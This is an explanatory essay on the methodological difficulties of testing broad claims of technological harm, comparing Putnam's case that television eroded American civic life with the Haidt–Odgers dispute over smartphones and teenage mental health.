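# Civic decline, smartphones and teenage mental health: why broad claims of technological harm are hard to test

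## What a diffuse harm claim is and why it is hard to test

A diffuse harm claim is a claim that a widely adopted technology slowly worsens a whole society through many small effects. Each person loses a little, perhaps an evening at a club or an hour of sleep, and after ten or thirty years the losses show up in national statistics. Academics have long disputed two such claims. One is that television wore down American community life in the second half of the twentieth century. The other is that smartphones and social media made a generation of teenagers ill in the 2010s.

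The older dispute began with *Bowling Alone* (Putnam, 1995), an article in which the Harvard political scientist Robert Putnam argued that Americans were losing social capital, meaning the networks, norms and trust that help people act together. The title refers to a change between 1980 and 1993, when the number of Americans who bowled rose by 10 per cent while bowling in organised leagues fell by 40 per cent. The article treated television as one of several possible causes, along with women's entry into paid work, residential mobility and changes in the family and the economy. In a follow-up essay for The American Prospect, Putnam wrote that "the culprit is television", but said near the end that the evidence was "not yet enough to convict". In his 2000 book, also called *Bowling Alone*, he used far more data and attributed the decline to a wider range of causes. *Robert Putnam, social capital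 and civic community*, an online profile of his work, lists generational change, television and suburban sprawl among the main causes given in the book.

The dispute over phones centres on what Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, calls the social media hypothesis, the claim that mass adoption of social media caused a large share of the fall in teenage mental health. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, set off the dispute with *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?* (2017), which described abrupt shifts in teenagers' moods and habits around 2012, when the share of Americans who owned a smartphone passed 50 per cent. By 11 August 2017, Guernsey (2017) was relaying the objection that Twenge's evidence was "cherry-picked" and merely correlational. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the argument in a 2024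 book, *The Anxious Generation*. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who had studied young people's mental health for twenty years, reviewed it for Nature in *The great rewiring* (2024) and wrote that science did not support its central suggestion. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch restated their case in a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues), an annual survey of wellbeing.

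People who study AI's effects on society look at these cases because some claims about AI are of the same kind. One example is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI is adopted step by step. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, argue that researchers should correct the recurring shortcomings of research on the internet and young people before the coming wave of AI studies.

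### Why a drug side effect is easier to test

Suppose doctors suspect that a blood-pressure pill damages the liver. They can measure the dose in milligrams and the outcome by the level of certain enzymes in a blood sample. They can also give half the patients a placebo, and that group stays untreated because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's liver. Real drug trials are messier, but they start from something close to this.

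A diffuse harm claim has none of these advantages. An hour of social media might mean messaging a cousin or watching strangers' videos, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from both. Felton treats "using social media" as a treatment with many versions, and notes that the platforms have changed, with more images and more features that keep people scrolling. In a Science article summarised by the University of Cambridge, Amy Orben of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell argue that online technology now changes too fast for the methods scientists use to measure its harms.

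The outcome is no easier to measure. Nobody can measure social capital directly, and Putnam conceded in his first article that it has more than one dimension, so critics could choose other indicators. The Washington Post's *The "Bowling alone" Phenomenon is Bunk* (1995) used softball instead of bowling, and reported that the number of Americans who played it rose from 27 million to 40 million between 1972 and 1990. The bowling and softball figures can both be correct, and people who disagree about which better represents civic life will disagree about whether there is a decline to explain.

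Diffuse harm claims are also hard to test because there is no untreated group to compare with users. About 10 per cent of American homes had a television in 1950, and 90 per cent had one by 1959. The remaining tenth were not a random sample of the country, and their neighbours were now staying in to watch. Similarly, a teenager without social media today is affected by her friends' use if they make their plans in an app. This effect of one person's use on other people is called spillover. Because of it, a study that compares users with abstainers may be comparing two groups that the technology has already changed.

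### The five links

A diffuse harm claim is a chain of five smaller claims, and it needs all of them:

1. The outcome got worse.
2. Exposure to the technology rose at a fitting time.
3. Exposure harms individuals.
4. The harm to individuals adds up to the size of the trend.
5. Rival causes do not explain the trend as well.

Strong evidence for one of these does not establish the next. For instance, a graph showing an outcome getting worse as exposure rises can be persuasive. On the first day of her graduate statistics class, Odgers draws two such lines for very different things and asks the students what is going on. Within minutes they are usually telling elaborate stories about how one could cause the other. The graph fits those stories, but it would also fit a coincidence or a third change that drove both lines.

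Even if something harms individuals, it may not explain a decline across society, because exposure to it may not have risen. Putnam once suspected that civic life had declined because Americans were moving house too often to put down roots, and many studies do find that settled residents take more part in community life. But about 20 per cent of Americans changed residence each year in the 1950s, compared with about 17 per cent in the 1990s, so more frequent moving cannot explain the decline.

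A technology can double the risk of depression among its heavy users and still explain only a small part of a rise among all teenagers. Suppose that 10 in every 100 teenagers are depressed before a new technology arrives. Afterwards, 20 in every 100 become heavy users, and heavy use doubles their risk from 10 to 20 per cent. Of those 20 heavy users, 4 are now depressed instead of 2, which raises the rate for all teenagers from 10 to 12 per cent. If surveys show a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, the doubled risk accounts for 2 of the 10 extra points. Parents have good reason to care about the doubling, but it leaves the other 8 points unexplained.

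The sum can also be too low, because a study of individuals may miss effects on the group. Twenge reports that teenagers who spend more time on social media also, on average, see their friends in person more often, because sociable people do more of both. Yet the number of teenagers who met their friends nearly every day fell by more than 40 per cent between 2000 and 2015. A researcher with only the first finding might conclude that social media brings teenagers together. The technology may have emptied the places where everyone used to meet, affecting users and non-users alike, but these two findings on their own don't establish that either.

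Haidt and Rausch, in their chapter for Helliwell and colleagues, separate two questions that are often confused in the debate. The product safety question is whether ordinary use of social media harms the teenagers who use it now. The historical trends question is whether the spread of social media caused the rise in teenage mental illness in the 2010s. They answer yes to both, but grant that their evidence of present harm makes the historical claim more plausible without proving it. Odgers makes a similar distinction. She sees no evidence that the platforms are driving an epidemic, but still thinks they need considerable reform. A reader can therefore accept the case that social media harms individuals and still reject the claim that it caused the trend.

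The social media hypothesis is a claim about what caused something that has already happened, and Felton knows of no formal method for settling such claims about population trends. In Felton's example, a trial can show how much heart surgery raises patients' chances of survival, but not whether Alice, who had the operation and lived, would have lived without it. Researchers have to rule out rival causes informally, which is difficult when two causes strengthen each other, because there may be no single correct way to divide the blame. Other forces may also push in the opposite direction. Putnam estimated that rising education alone should have increased American social capital by 15 to 20 per cent over two decades, so the decline that needs explaining is larger than the one in the surveys.

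### The basic tools

Much of the statistical argument concerns harm to individuals, and it usually starts from a correlation, meaning that two measurements tend to rise and fall together. The most familiar problem with correlations is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, creating a misleading link between them. Putnam gives a hypothetical example. Suppose parents join more clubs than childless people do, but only because parents tend to be older and older people join more clubs whether or not they have children. The link between parenthood and joining would then be spurious, and it would not show that the falling birth rate had contributed to the decline of clubs. Researchers can check for this by comparing parents and childless people of the same age, but they can make such comparisons only for factors that someone has measured.

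Reverse causation is a separate problem, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Americans who read newspapers take more part in civic life, but people who have lost interest in their town may stop buying the local paper. Research on social media faces the same problem. Odgers reads the studies that follow teenagers over time as evidence that those who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cites do not support that reading, and that earlier use predicts later depression. The influence may run both ways, and *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a review of five years of research, describes the relationship as bidirectional.

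Even a causal link may be too weak to matter, so researchers report an effect size, the magnitude of a difference or a link. They often express it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. On the Warwick–Edinburgh scale of mental wellbeing, national samples average about 51 points with a standard deviation of about 7, so roughly two thirds of people score between 44 and 58. Haidt and Rausch cite a pooled analysis of 32 experiments in which cutting down on social media improved wellbeing by 0.22 standard deviations, which would be about one and a half points on that scale.

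The other common unit is the correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. A large review that Haidt and Rausch discuss found *r* = 0.01 between social media use and a broad blend of wellbeing measures, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation between people in one measure that the other statistically accounts for. For depression that is 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7 per cent. A correlation cannot show whether one thing influences the other, or in which direction. It also depends heavily on the outcome chosen, as the gap between 0.01 and 0.18 shows.

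Randomised trials deal with both confounding and reverse causation. Helliwell and colleagues' report describes one in which researchers randomly assigned 220 distressed Americans aged 17 to 25 either to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks or to carry on as usual. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, in income, family troubles and even things nobody measured. It also prevents participants' moods from determining which group they join. Those who cut down reported less depression and anxiety than the others.

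That is good evidence about cutting down for three weeks. The social media hypothesis, as Felton points out, is about joining in early adolescence and staying for years while nearly everyone else joins too. The trial and the hypothesis therefore have different estimands, the statisticians' term for the exact quantity a study is trying to estimate. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) observe in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that surveys and other non-experimental studies often find worrying links, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null effects, and that people summarising the field usually side with the trials. If the trials estimate a different quantity, a small result from them is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it looks.

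A natural experiment gets closer to the scale of the claim. In this kind of study, circumstances rather than a researcher give some people a technology before others. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so researchers could compare the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges still waiting. Haidt and Rausch report that symptoms of mental illness rose soon after Facebook arrived. Since much of a campus could join within a short time, the comparison can pick up spillover between students that a trial of scattered individuals would miss. It rests on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed in the same way at the early and late colleges. If Facebook went first to colleges where students' mental health was already getting worse, the comparison would be confounded. The students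 also joined before the iPhone existed, so even an unconfounded result would concern a rather different product from the one teenagers used on their phones in 2012.

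## Putnam's case for civic decline and the blame on television

Putnam took his best-known figures from the General Social Survey, which had questioned a national sample of Americans nearly every year since 1972. He reported that, among people with the same amount of schooling, group membership had fallen by about a quarter since 1974, and social trust, the belief that most people can be trusted, had fallen by about a third since 1972. The fall across the whole population was smaller, at 15 to 20 per cent for membership and 20 to 25 per cent for trust, because Americans had become better educated over the period and better-educated people join more groups and trust others more.

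He found similar falls in other records. In 1965, 1975 and 1985, researchers had asked samples of Americans to write down everything they did in a day. Over those twenty years, time spent visiting and socialising informally fell by perhaps a quarter, and time spent on clubs and organisations by about half. Membership of the Elks lodges, the League of Women Voters, the Red Cross, the trade unions and similar bodies had fallen by 25 to 50 per cent over two to three decades. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of Americans who worked for a political party fell by 56 per cent, and the share who went to a meeting on town or school affairs by 39 per cent. In *Robert Putnam on the decline of civic life*, an interview with Keough about his 2000 book, Putnam still discussed meetings first among the signs of decline.

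Putnam (1995) acknowledged in *Tuning In, Tuning Out*, the longer journal version of his essay on television, that none of these sources is good enough on its own. Membership rolls go back furthest but may miss newer organisations. The diaries record real hours, but they come from small samples that are not fully comparable. The surveys cover many kinds of group, but most of their trends start in the mid-1970s, a decade or more after the decline is supposed to have begun. Putnam answered that measures with such different faults had all moved the same way. Some researchers still dispute that there was a general decline, but those looking for a cause took it as given.

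### Four tests for each suspect

Putnam listed eleven groups of possible causes, from the pressure of work to the welfare state, and tried to rule them out. For each one, he asked whether people exposed to it were less engaged, and whether that was still true when he compared otherwise similar people. He also asked whether the factor had changed during the decline in a way that could explain it, and whether it might be a result of disengagement instead of a cause.

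Putnam rejected residential mobility as an explanation for the decline because Americans were not moving house more often than before. He also rejected the growth of the suburbs. People in suburbs were slightly more trusting and engaged than people in the cities nearby, so a move to the suburbs should have raised the national figures. Trust and membership had also fallen by nearly the same amount in cities, suburbs, small towns and the countryside.

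Of the possible causes on Putnam's list, education had the strongest correlation with civic engagement, but it had risen while engagement fell. The share of adults with more than twelve years of schooling rose from 28 to 50 per cent in about two decades. Putnam therefore held education constant when he examined the other possible causes.

The evidence counted against long working hours, which had seemed a more promising explanation because far more Americans said they always felt rushed. Employed people belonged to slightly more groups than people without jobs, and workers with longer hours were more engaged than other workers. They found the time partly by watching almost 30 per cent less television than everyone else. It was also unclear whether hours had risen. The economist Juliet Schor reported that they were lengthening, but one set of time-diary researchers found that the average American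 had gained five hours of free time a week between 1965 and 1985. Membership and trust had in any case fallen just as much among people without paid work.

Putnam had once suspected that women's entry into paid work was the most important cause of the decline. Group membership had fallen by 20 to 25 per cent a decade among women, compared with 10 to 15 per cent among men. But working women belonged to slightly more groups than housewives, and the decline was somewhat steeper among housewives. He judged the explanation "not proven" but did not rule it out, because the women who took jobs may have been the ones who would otherwise have run the local associations.

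That possibility damages the method, as an example shows. Suppose a town has 100 housewives. Forty are organisers who belong to three groups each, and the other sixty belong to one each, so the average is 1.8. Thirty of the organisers then take jobs, and each gives up one group. The working women now average 2 groups, while the average among the remaining housewives has fallen to about 1.3. Surveys would show that working women belong to more groups and that membership has declined among housewives, even though paid work was the only reason anyone left a group.

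### The case against television

The timing of television's spread fit the decline in civic engagement. The Americans born between about 1910 and 1940, whom Putnam called the "long civic generation", were the last to grow up without television, and each later generation was less engaged. People also kept watching more after nearly every home had a set. Viewing hours rose by 17 to 20 per cent in the 1960s and by another 7 to 8 per cent in the 1970s. By the 1990s television took up about 40 per cent of the average American's free time, a third more than in 1965.

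Television also had an obvious way of doing harm, because people who spend an evening watching it can't spend that evening at the lodge or with their neighbours. People who do more of one leisure activity usually do more of others. For example, people who listen to a lot of classical music are more likely than others to go to baseball games. Putnam described television as the main exception, the one pastime that seemed to keep people at home. He also cited research in which heavy viewers thought worse of other people, although he acknowledged that distrustful people may simply watch more.

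Putnam also compared individuals of similar education, income, age, race, sex, work status and place of residence, and found that those who watched more television trusted others less and belonged to fewer groups. Newspaper readers showed the opposite pattern. Once he accounted for education, people who read more newspapers than average and watched less television belonged to 76 per cent more organisations than people who did the reverse.

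Putnam used the link between viewing and engagement to estimate that the growth in viewing might directly account for a quarter to a half of the total drop in social capital. Suppose each extra daily hour of television goes with 0.1 fewer memberships, and average viewing rises by one hour. Average membership should then fall by 0.1. If it actually fell by 0.3, television would account for a third of the decline. This calculation is valid only if the link is entirely causal. But people who do not want to join clubs have more evenings free for television, and comparing people of the same age and income does not remove differences in their desire to join.

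Putnam's argument from generational timing concerns growing up with television in the house, whereas his correlation concerns how much adults watch now. An adult raised on television might watch little and still never have formed the habit of joining groups. Evidence for one effect is therefore weak evidence for the other, and the estimate of a quarter to a half covers only current viewing.

Putnam tested possible causes of civic decline other than television by checking whether engagement had also fallen among people they did not affect. He ruled out family breakdown as a major cause partly because engagement had fallen substantially even among the happily married. He did not apply this check to television, and neither of his articles on the causes reports whether engagement also fell among people who watched very little of it.

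### The shares of blame in the 2000 book

In *Bowling Alone*, Putnam attributed roughly half of the decline to generational change and about a quarter to electronic entertainment, above all television. He attributed about 10 per cent to pressures of time and money, including those on two-career families, and about another 10 per cent to suburban sprawl and commuting. Generational change and television overlap, because people raised on television count under both, and he put the overlap at 10 to 15 per cent of the decline. Without double counting, the four causes account for 80 to 85 per cent. Putnam pieced these rough estimates together factor by factor rather than deriving them from a single statistical model.

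Attributing half of the decline, the largest share, to the replacement of one generation by another identifies who stopped joining but doesn't explain why. Putnam had already made this point in 1995, when he wrote that the generational finding "merely reformulates our central puzzle". If television made the later generations different, its true share is well above a quarter, but if something else did, the half should be attributed to that cause instead.

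Putnam gave two of the smaller shares to causes he had largely ruled out five years earlier. In *Tuning In, Tuning Out*, he held that his data ruled out suburbanisation as such, and that neither time nor money could be a principal cause. That elimination was less final than it sounded, though the two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because a cause of 10 per cent is not a principal one and sprawl is more than living in a suburb.

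### What the critics would have put on the list

In her 1996 reply, *Does Television Erode Social Capital?*, the political scientist Pippa Norris argued that it matters what people watch, because those who follow news and current affairs tend to be more engaged. Putnam accepted in his book that news viewers take more part in civic life, and blamed entertainment television instead. Narrowing the claim was sensible, but the correlation still doesn't show that entertainment television causes disengagement. The natural explanation for Norris's finding is that people who already care about public affairs choose to watch the news, and people who don't care may likewise choose game shows.

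Theda Skocpol, a political scientist and sociologist at Harvard, thought Putnam focused on the wrong people. She described the great American associations as national federations with local chapters, in which professionals and business people took leading roles alongside less privileged members. Active government, she argued, often helped these federations grow. From the 1960s, in her account, educated elites moved their money and energy to lobbying groups run by paid staff. The chapters declined because these organisers left, and ordinary members had less to join.

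Putnam had considered the new lobbying groups only as a possible objection to the claim of decline, and set them aside because their members pay a subscription and never meet. He considered government mainly to test the theory that it crowds out voluntary effort, though he allowed that some public programmes may build trust and social capital. Across nineteen rich countries, he found that trust and membership were, if anything, higher where the state was larger, which fits Skocpol's view. The change she described happened to organisations, so a survey that compares individuals by hours of television or work would have little chance of detecting it.

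The political theorist Jean Cohen went further and rejected the concept of social capital. In *Bowling Alone after (almost) 20 years*, Levine explains that Cohen valued associations for the political discussion they produce, which makes a bowling league a poor example and a union or protest movement a good one. The baby boomers, whose low membership Putnam lamented, had built environmental, feminist and community movements. Cohen wanted to separate the components of the composite measure because she thought some were good and others bad. Putnam partly anticipated this in his articles, where he agreed that militias and youth gangs have social capital too and argued that who benefits from it is a question for evidence, not definition. In the 1990s Levine thought Cohen's criticism was among the strongest, but he later moved towards Putnam because he had come to believe that the movements she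 admired depended on a general habit of joining.

Cohen's objection was mainly about value, but it also matters for causes, because the components of social capital may have declined for different reasons. The economists Costa and Kahn (2002), in *Understanding the American Decline in Social Capital, 1952-1998*, found that they probably did. They estimated changes over time in how likely people aged 25 to 54 were to volunteer, belong to a group or entertain at home, adjusting for age, education and other personal traits. They then added measures of inequality and diversity in each person's metropolitan area to see how much of the change disappeared.

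They measured inequality by the Gini coefficient of men's full-time wages, which is 0 when everyone earns the same. It rose from 0.266 in 1970 to 0.333 in 1990. They measured diversity as 1 − Σs², where each *s* is one group's share of the population. This is the chance that two randomly chosen residents come from different groups, so a city split 90 to 10 between two groups scores 0.18 and one split 50 to 50 scores 0.5.

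Between 1974 and 1989 the chance of volunteering fell by 3.1 percentage points among men and 6.3 among women. Wage inequality accounted for 77 per cent of the men's decline, half of the women's, and about a third of the fall in group membership. Neither inequality nor diversity explained why people entertained less at home. Home entertaining declined most among women, and Costa and Kahn suspected that women's careers played a part. Television was a poor explanation because women's viewing had not risen since 1975. Costa and Kahn concluded that television and the passing of the civic generation together could explain at most 22 to 60 per cent of the decline, depending on the measure.

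Costa and Kahn's own explanation is also correlational. Unequal cities differ from equal ones in many other ways, and when Costa and Kahn tried to isolate the effect of inequality with a stricter method, the estimates became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Still, they showed how much the share of the decline attributed to each cause depends on which causes are considered. At the same ages, Americans born between 1941 and 1955 were 8 percentage points less likely to volunteer than those born between 1926 and 1940. Allowing for inequality halved that gap, so part of what Putnam had counted as generational change could have been an effect of inequality.

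### Elimination when the list is open

Putnam had considered inequality and dismissed it because engagement had fallen at every level of income, and slightly more among the affluent. That is a reasonable argument against personal hardship as the cause, but not against inequality, which is a property of a whole city. If people withdraw from associations because their neighbours have become less like them, rich and poor residents will both withdraw. Putnam repeatedly ruled out causes because the decline was just as steep among people who were not directly exposed to them, but this reasoning can wrongly rule out any cause that works through the community as a whole.

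In a 2005 retrospective for The American Prospect, Putnam conceded that his analysis had overlooked growing inequality, growing diversity and the decay of organisations that mobilise people. He also complained that many readers thought he blamed television for everything. His complaint is fair if they were reading his book, but less so if they were reading the essay in which he called television "the culprit".

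Elimination can identify the cause of civic decline if the list of candidates is complete and only one of them is responsible. Suppose there was a single cause, and someone initially gives television a 20 per cent chance of being it, the ten other candidates 40 per cent between them, and causes nobody has thought of the remaining 40 per cent. If tests rule out all ten, television's chance rises to one in three, but an unlisted cause is still twice as likely. Elimination is even less reliable when there are several causes, because a factor that does little alone may have a large effect in combination with others. Putnam himself allowed for several causes when he compared the case to *Murder on the Orient Express*.

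Eliminating other explanations worked best for residential mobility, where one reliable series of figures was enough to rule out a popular theory. But it could not show that television caused the decline. Putnam needed direct evidence that television changes civic life, and he cited one such study, in which people of all ages took less part in community activities after television reached a Canadian town. Benjamin Olken's *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* later found less participation in Indonesian villages with better reception. Such studies also rely on assumptions, but they do not require a complete list of everything that changed in America after 1960.

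## The case against smartphones and social media, and Odgers's reply

Haidt, like Putnam writing about television, argues that a new device took up hours that people used to spend together. In his account, American parents grew afraid of abduction in the 1980s and 1990s and stopped letting their children roam. Then, between about 2010 and 2015, teenagers exchanged flip phones for smartphones with social media. Haidt calls the whole change a move from a play-based to a phone-based childhood. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jonathan Haidt on Adjusting to Smartphones and Social Media* (2024), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that half of his book is about childhood itself. He thinks children need hours of unsupervised play to learn to plan games, enforce rules and get over fights. He called the phone an "experience blocker" because it leaves less time for almost everything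 else.

According to *Is Jonathan Haidt right about smartphones?* (2025), a feature in the British education magazine Tes, Haidt blames smartphones for four main harms: less time with friends, less sleep, fragmented attention and addiction. For time with friends, he relies on surveys of how Americans spend their day. People aged 15 to 24 used to spend more than two hours a day with friends, compared with 20 or 30 minutes for middle-aged people, and the gap began to close quickly around 2012. On attention, he argues that technology companies learned to deliver small rewards unpredictably, which keeps users checking their phones and makes everything else feel dull. He now thinks the harm to attention is greater than the harm to mental health.

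Haidt estimates that around 10 per cent of teenagers use these products compulsively. David Ellis, a behavioural scientist at the University of Bath, distrusts the questionnaires behind such figures. When he and his colleagues applied the same scoring methods to friendship, they classified 80 per cent of their sample as addicted to their friends.

Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, report several findings that could explain why social media would harm girls more than boys. American girls average 5.3 hours a day on social media and boys 4.4. Girls also seem more exposed to social comparison. In an internal Instagram survey, 37 per cent of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26 per cent of all users. The link between use and poor mental health is strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15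 for boys, which Haidt and Rausch connect with puberty, when experience shapes the brain more easily than usual. For boys, Haidt worries more about online games, which they play alone in their rooms with headphones on.

Cowen pointed out that the Covid lockdowns, which kept teenagers from their friends, barely affected young people's wellbeing by Haidt's own account. Haidt answered that teenagers were already seeing so little of each other by 2019 that the lockdowns only continued the trend. Cowen replied that closing the schools must have taken away many more hours together. If teenagers lost those hours without much harm, phones are unlikely to cause depression mainly by reducing time with friends.

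### From present harm to a historical cause

Haidt (2023) called social media a "substantial cause" of depression and anxiety, but does not claim it is the only one. Haidt and Rausch now defend the same position by asking whether social media is a safe product. They count a product as safe if ordinary use neither substantially raises the risk of mental illness nor regularly exposes young people to serious direct harms. Direct harms include bullying, drug sales and sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. Indirect harms, such as anxiety and depression, build up gradually. Haidt and Rausch know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents suffer the direct harms every year. By their definition, a reader can therefore judge the platforms unsafe without accepting any claim about depression.

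Haidt and Rausch then address the historical trends question by estimating how many young people are harmed. The United States has about 43 million people aged 10 to 19, so if 90 per cent use social media, there are 39 million users. If 10 per cent of those use it compulsively, nearly 4 million are affected, and if 45 per cent lose sleep, the share who said so in a poll of teenagers, 17.5 million are. Haidt and Rausch conclude that more than 10 million young Americans are probably harmed each year, and that harm on this scale must show up in national figures. They also argue that evidence of harm should make the historical claim more plausible, since evidence of safety would have made it less plausible.

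That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how much more plausible the claim becomes. A count of people harmed today doesn't measure change since 2010. Some of the teenagers bullied on Snapchat would once have been bullied at school, and others have found friends online whom they would not otherwise have met. The products have also changed, and much of the current evidence concerns TikTok, which American teenagers did not have in 2012, when the rise was beginning.

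Some of the counts are also rough. Haidt and Rausch take 13 per cent of 39 million to estimate that 5.7 million young Americans receive unwanted sexual advances in a given week, but the correct product is about 5.1 million. The 13 per cent comes from Instagram users aged 13 to 15 worldwide, and Haidt and Rausch apply it to Americans aged 10 to 19 who use any platform.

### What teenagers, parents and company staff report

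Haidt and Rausch rely heavily on what they call testimony. Their best-known example is a Harris poll that asked 1,006 Americans aged 18 to 27 whether they wished various products had never been invented. Haidt and Will Johnson, the polling company's chief executive, reported the results in *What does Gen Z really think about social media?* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2024). They found that 50 per cent wished X had never been invented, while 47 per cent said the same of TikTok, 43 per cent of Snapchat and 34 per cent of Instagram. The figures were lower for the smartphone (21 per cent) and YouTube (15 per cent).

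In the same poll, 52 per cent said social media had benefited their own lives and 29 per cent said it had hurt them. Regret is a poor measure of personal harm, because someone can wish the platform X had never existed because of what it did to politics. Regret also does not follow the pattern that Haidt's thesis predicts for girls, since 55 per cent of men wished TikTok had never existed, compared with 39 per cent of women. The answers on emotional health fit his thesis better, with 44 per cent of women and 31 per cent of men reporting a negative effect.

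Teenagers are more likely to say that social media harms people their age than that it harms them personally. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed American teenagers and their parents, in results summarised by CHC, a children's health organisation in California. It found that 48 per cent of the teenagers thought social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, up from 32 per cent in 2022, but only 14 per cent thought it had a mostly negative effect on them. Haidt's book came out between the two surveys, and some of the increase may come from what teenagers had heard about social media. Asked about their own mental health, 25 per cent of girls and 14 per cent of boys said social media harmed it.

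Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026), in *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, asked 1,458 teenagers about each platform separately. Depending on the platform, 9 to 11 per cent of users said it hurt their mental health, 13 to 19 per cent said it helped, and more than 70 per cent said it did neither. But 37 per cent of TikTok users said the platform cut into their sleep, while 7 per cent said it improved it.

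Adults are more worried. A Harris Poll survey of parents found that 63 per cent wished TikTok had never been invented, and about as many said the same of guns. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 81 per cent said that social media made their patients' anxiety disorders worse. But clinicians rarely meet teenagers who are doing well.

Company documents released through whistleblowers and lawsuits are better evidence of direct harm than of an effect on depression. In 2022 Snap was receiving about 10,000 reports of sextortion a month, and staff believed that most cases went unreported. The documents on depression mostly record what users and employees believed. Meta's researchers wrote that teenagers blamed Instagram, unprompted, for rising anxiety and depression. This shows that the company had been warned, but the fact that Meta recorded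 these opinions doesn't make them better evidence of what caused a national trend.

Haidt and Rausch argue that such opinions should be treated as causal evidence, because they think social media is more like a food allergy than cancer. People can't tell what gave them cancer, because the disease appears years after the exposure. They are much better at spotting a food allergy, because they eat the food repeatedly and the reaction comes quickly.

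They are probably right about lost sleep or a humiliating message, but depression that develops over several years is more like the cancer. The comparison also conflicts with their claim that giving up social media for a day or two often makes people feel worse because of withdrawal. If so, a girl who feels miserable after a weekend off Instagram could conclude that it is good for her, and her testimony would understate the harm. Her testimony could also overstate the harm if she scrolls most on days when she already feels low and blames the scrolling. No teenager has experienced a version of the 2010s in which social media did not exist, so none can report from experience what it did to the generation.

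Researchers who listen to teenagers don't all reach the same conclusions, either. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026), danah boyd, who studies young people's use of technology, says teenagers taught her that Haidt was wrong.

### Odgers's reply

In her Nature review, Odgers wrote that she and hundreds of other researchers had searched for effects as large as Haidt's account implies and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She also cited the largest long-term study of adolescent brain development in the United States, which found no drastic changes linked to digital technology.

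Part of this quarrel is over the word "rewiring". Rausch told Greenfield (2024), in *Is teen social media use a crisis or moral panic?*, that he and Haidt meant a change in how young people deal with each other. But they also argue that habits formed in puberty may change the brain permanently, so Odgers was criticizing a claim they had made.

Odgers thinks that when heavy use and depression go together, the depression often comes first. An anxious girl may scroll at two in the morning because she can't sleep, or look for material about self-harm that her friends never see. She might spend no more time online than they do and still have a much worse experience there. This could explain why heavy users are more depressed than light users, but Odgers needs other causes to explain why more teenagers are depressed than in 2010.

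Odgers's review lists several causes that researchers have proposed for the long rise in American suicides, among them access to guns, violence, discrimination, sexual abuse, the opioid epidemic, economic hardship and isolation. She added that poorer families were still suffering from the 2008 financial crisis. Haidt replied in *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic* that if the crisis were to blame, depression should have risen most among poor teenagers. Twenge compared teenagers below the poverty line with those whose family income was at least twice the poverty line. The two groups had similar rates of depression until 2012, after which depression rose faster among the better-off. Haidt also asked how American school shootings could have led girls in Australia to harm themselves.

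Twenge's comparison is strong evidence against poverty as the main cause in America. It is weaker evidence against the other causes Odgers listed, and she had not proposed a single cause. Haidt told Tes that nobody had offered an alternative that explains the rise across countries. This is reasoning by elimination and has the same weakness as Putnam's argument. Different countries may also have had different troubles. Tamsin Ford, a child psychiatrist at Cambridge, mentions child poverty, closed youth clubs and a collapse in access to services when she explains the British figures. Haidt can fairly answer that separate causes would all have had to take effect at about the same time.

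Odgers thinks that wrongly blaming phones would do harm, because money and attention would go to phones while troubled teenagers went without help. She developed this argument in a TED talk in April 2026. *Stop blaming the phone*, an account of the talk by her university, UC Irvine, quotes her as saying that caregivers' mental health is by far the strongest predictor of children's mental health. Between 1999 and 2020, 1.2 million American children lost a parent to drugs or firearms, and the rate at which children lost a parent to an overdose doubled between 2011 and 2021. American secondary schools have one counsellor for every 500 students, and locking phones in pouches will not change that. She wants a tax on technology companies to pay for teachers, parks and mental health programmes.

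She also argued that bans would not achieve their aims. Teenagers would get round them and end up in less regulated parts of the internet, and companies would no longer have to fix their products. Teenagers who go online to escape adults who are hurting them would lose a refuge. According to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she said that no study had tested whether removing social media improves teenagers' mental health. Platformer found the talk disappointing because she hardly discussed the direct harms. That is a serious omission in a case against bans, since a minimum age that worked could be worth having just to prevent sextortion.

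Odgers's own explanation needs the same scrutiny as Haidt's. Overdose deaths among parents rose while teenagers' mental health got worse, but this is again two trends moving together, the kind of graph she warns her students about. The 1.2 million bereaved children amount to about 55,000 a year, too few to account for a national rise in depression, although probably many more parents were living with addiction than died. Parents and children also share genes, so a parent's depression can predict a child's without having caused it.

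Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, and Christopher Ferguson of Stetson University agree with Odgers that Haidt has not proved his case, but they emphasise different evidence. Przybylski argues that the link between use and poor mental health should have grown stronger as the platforms' algorithms became more sophisticated, and that it has not. This is a good test of harm to individual users, but a weaker one if the harm spills over to other people, because then the gap between heavy users and everyone else need not widen. Like Odgers, Przybylski would put the burden of safety on companies, comparing platforms to trampolines, which parents don't have to inspect for themselves.

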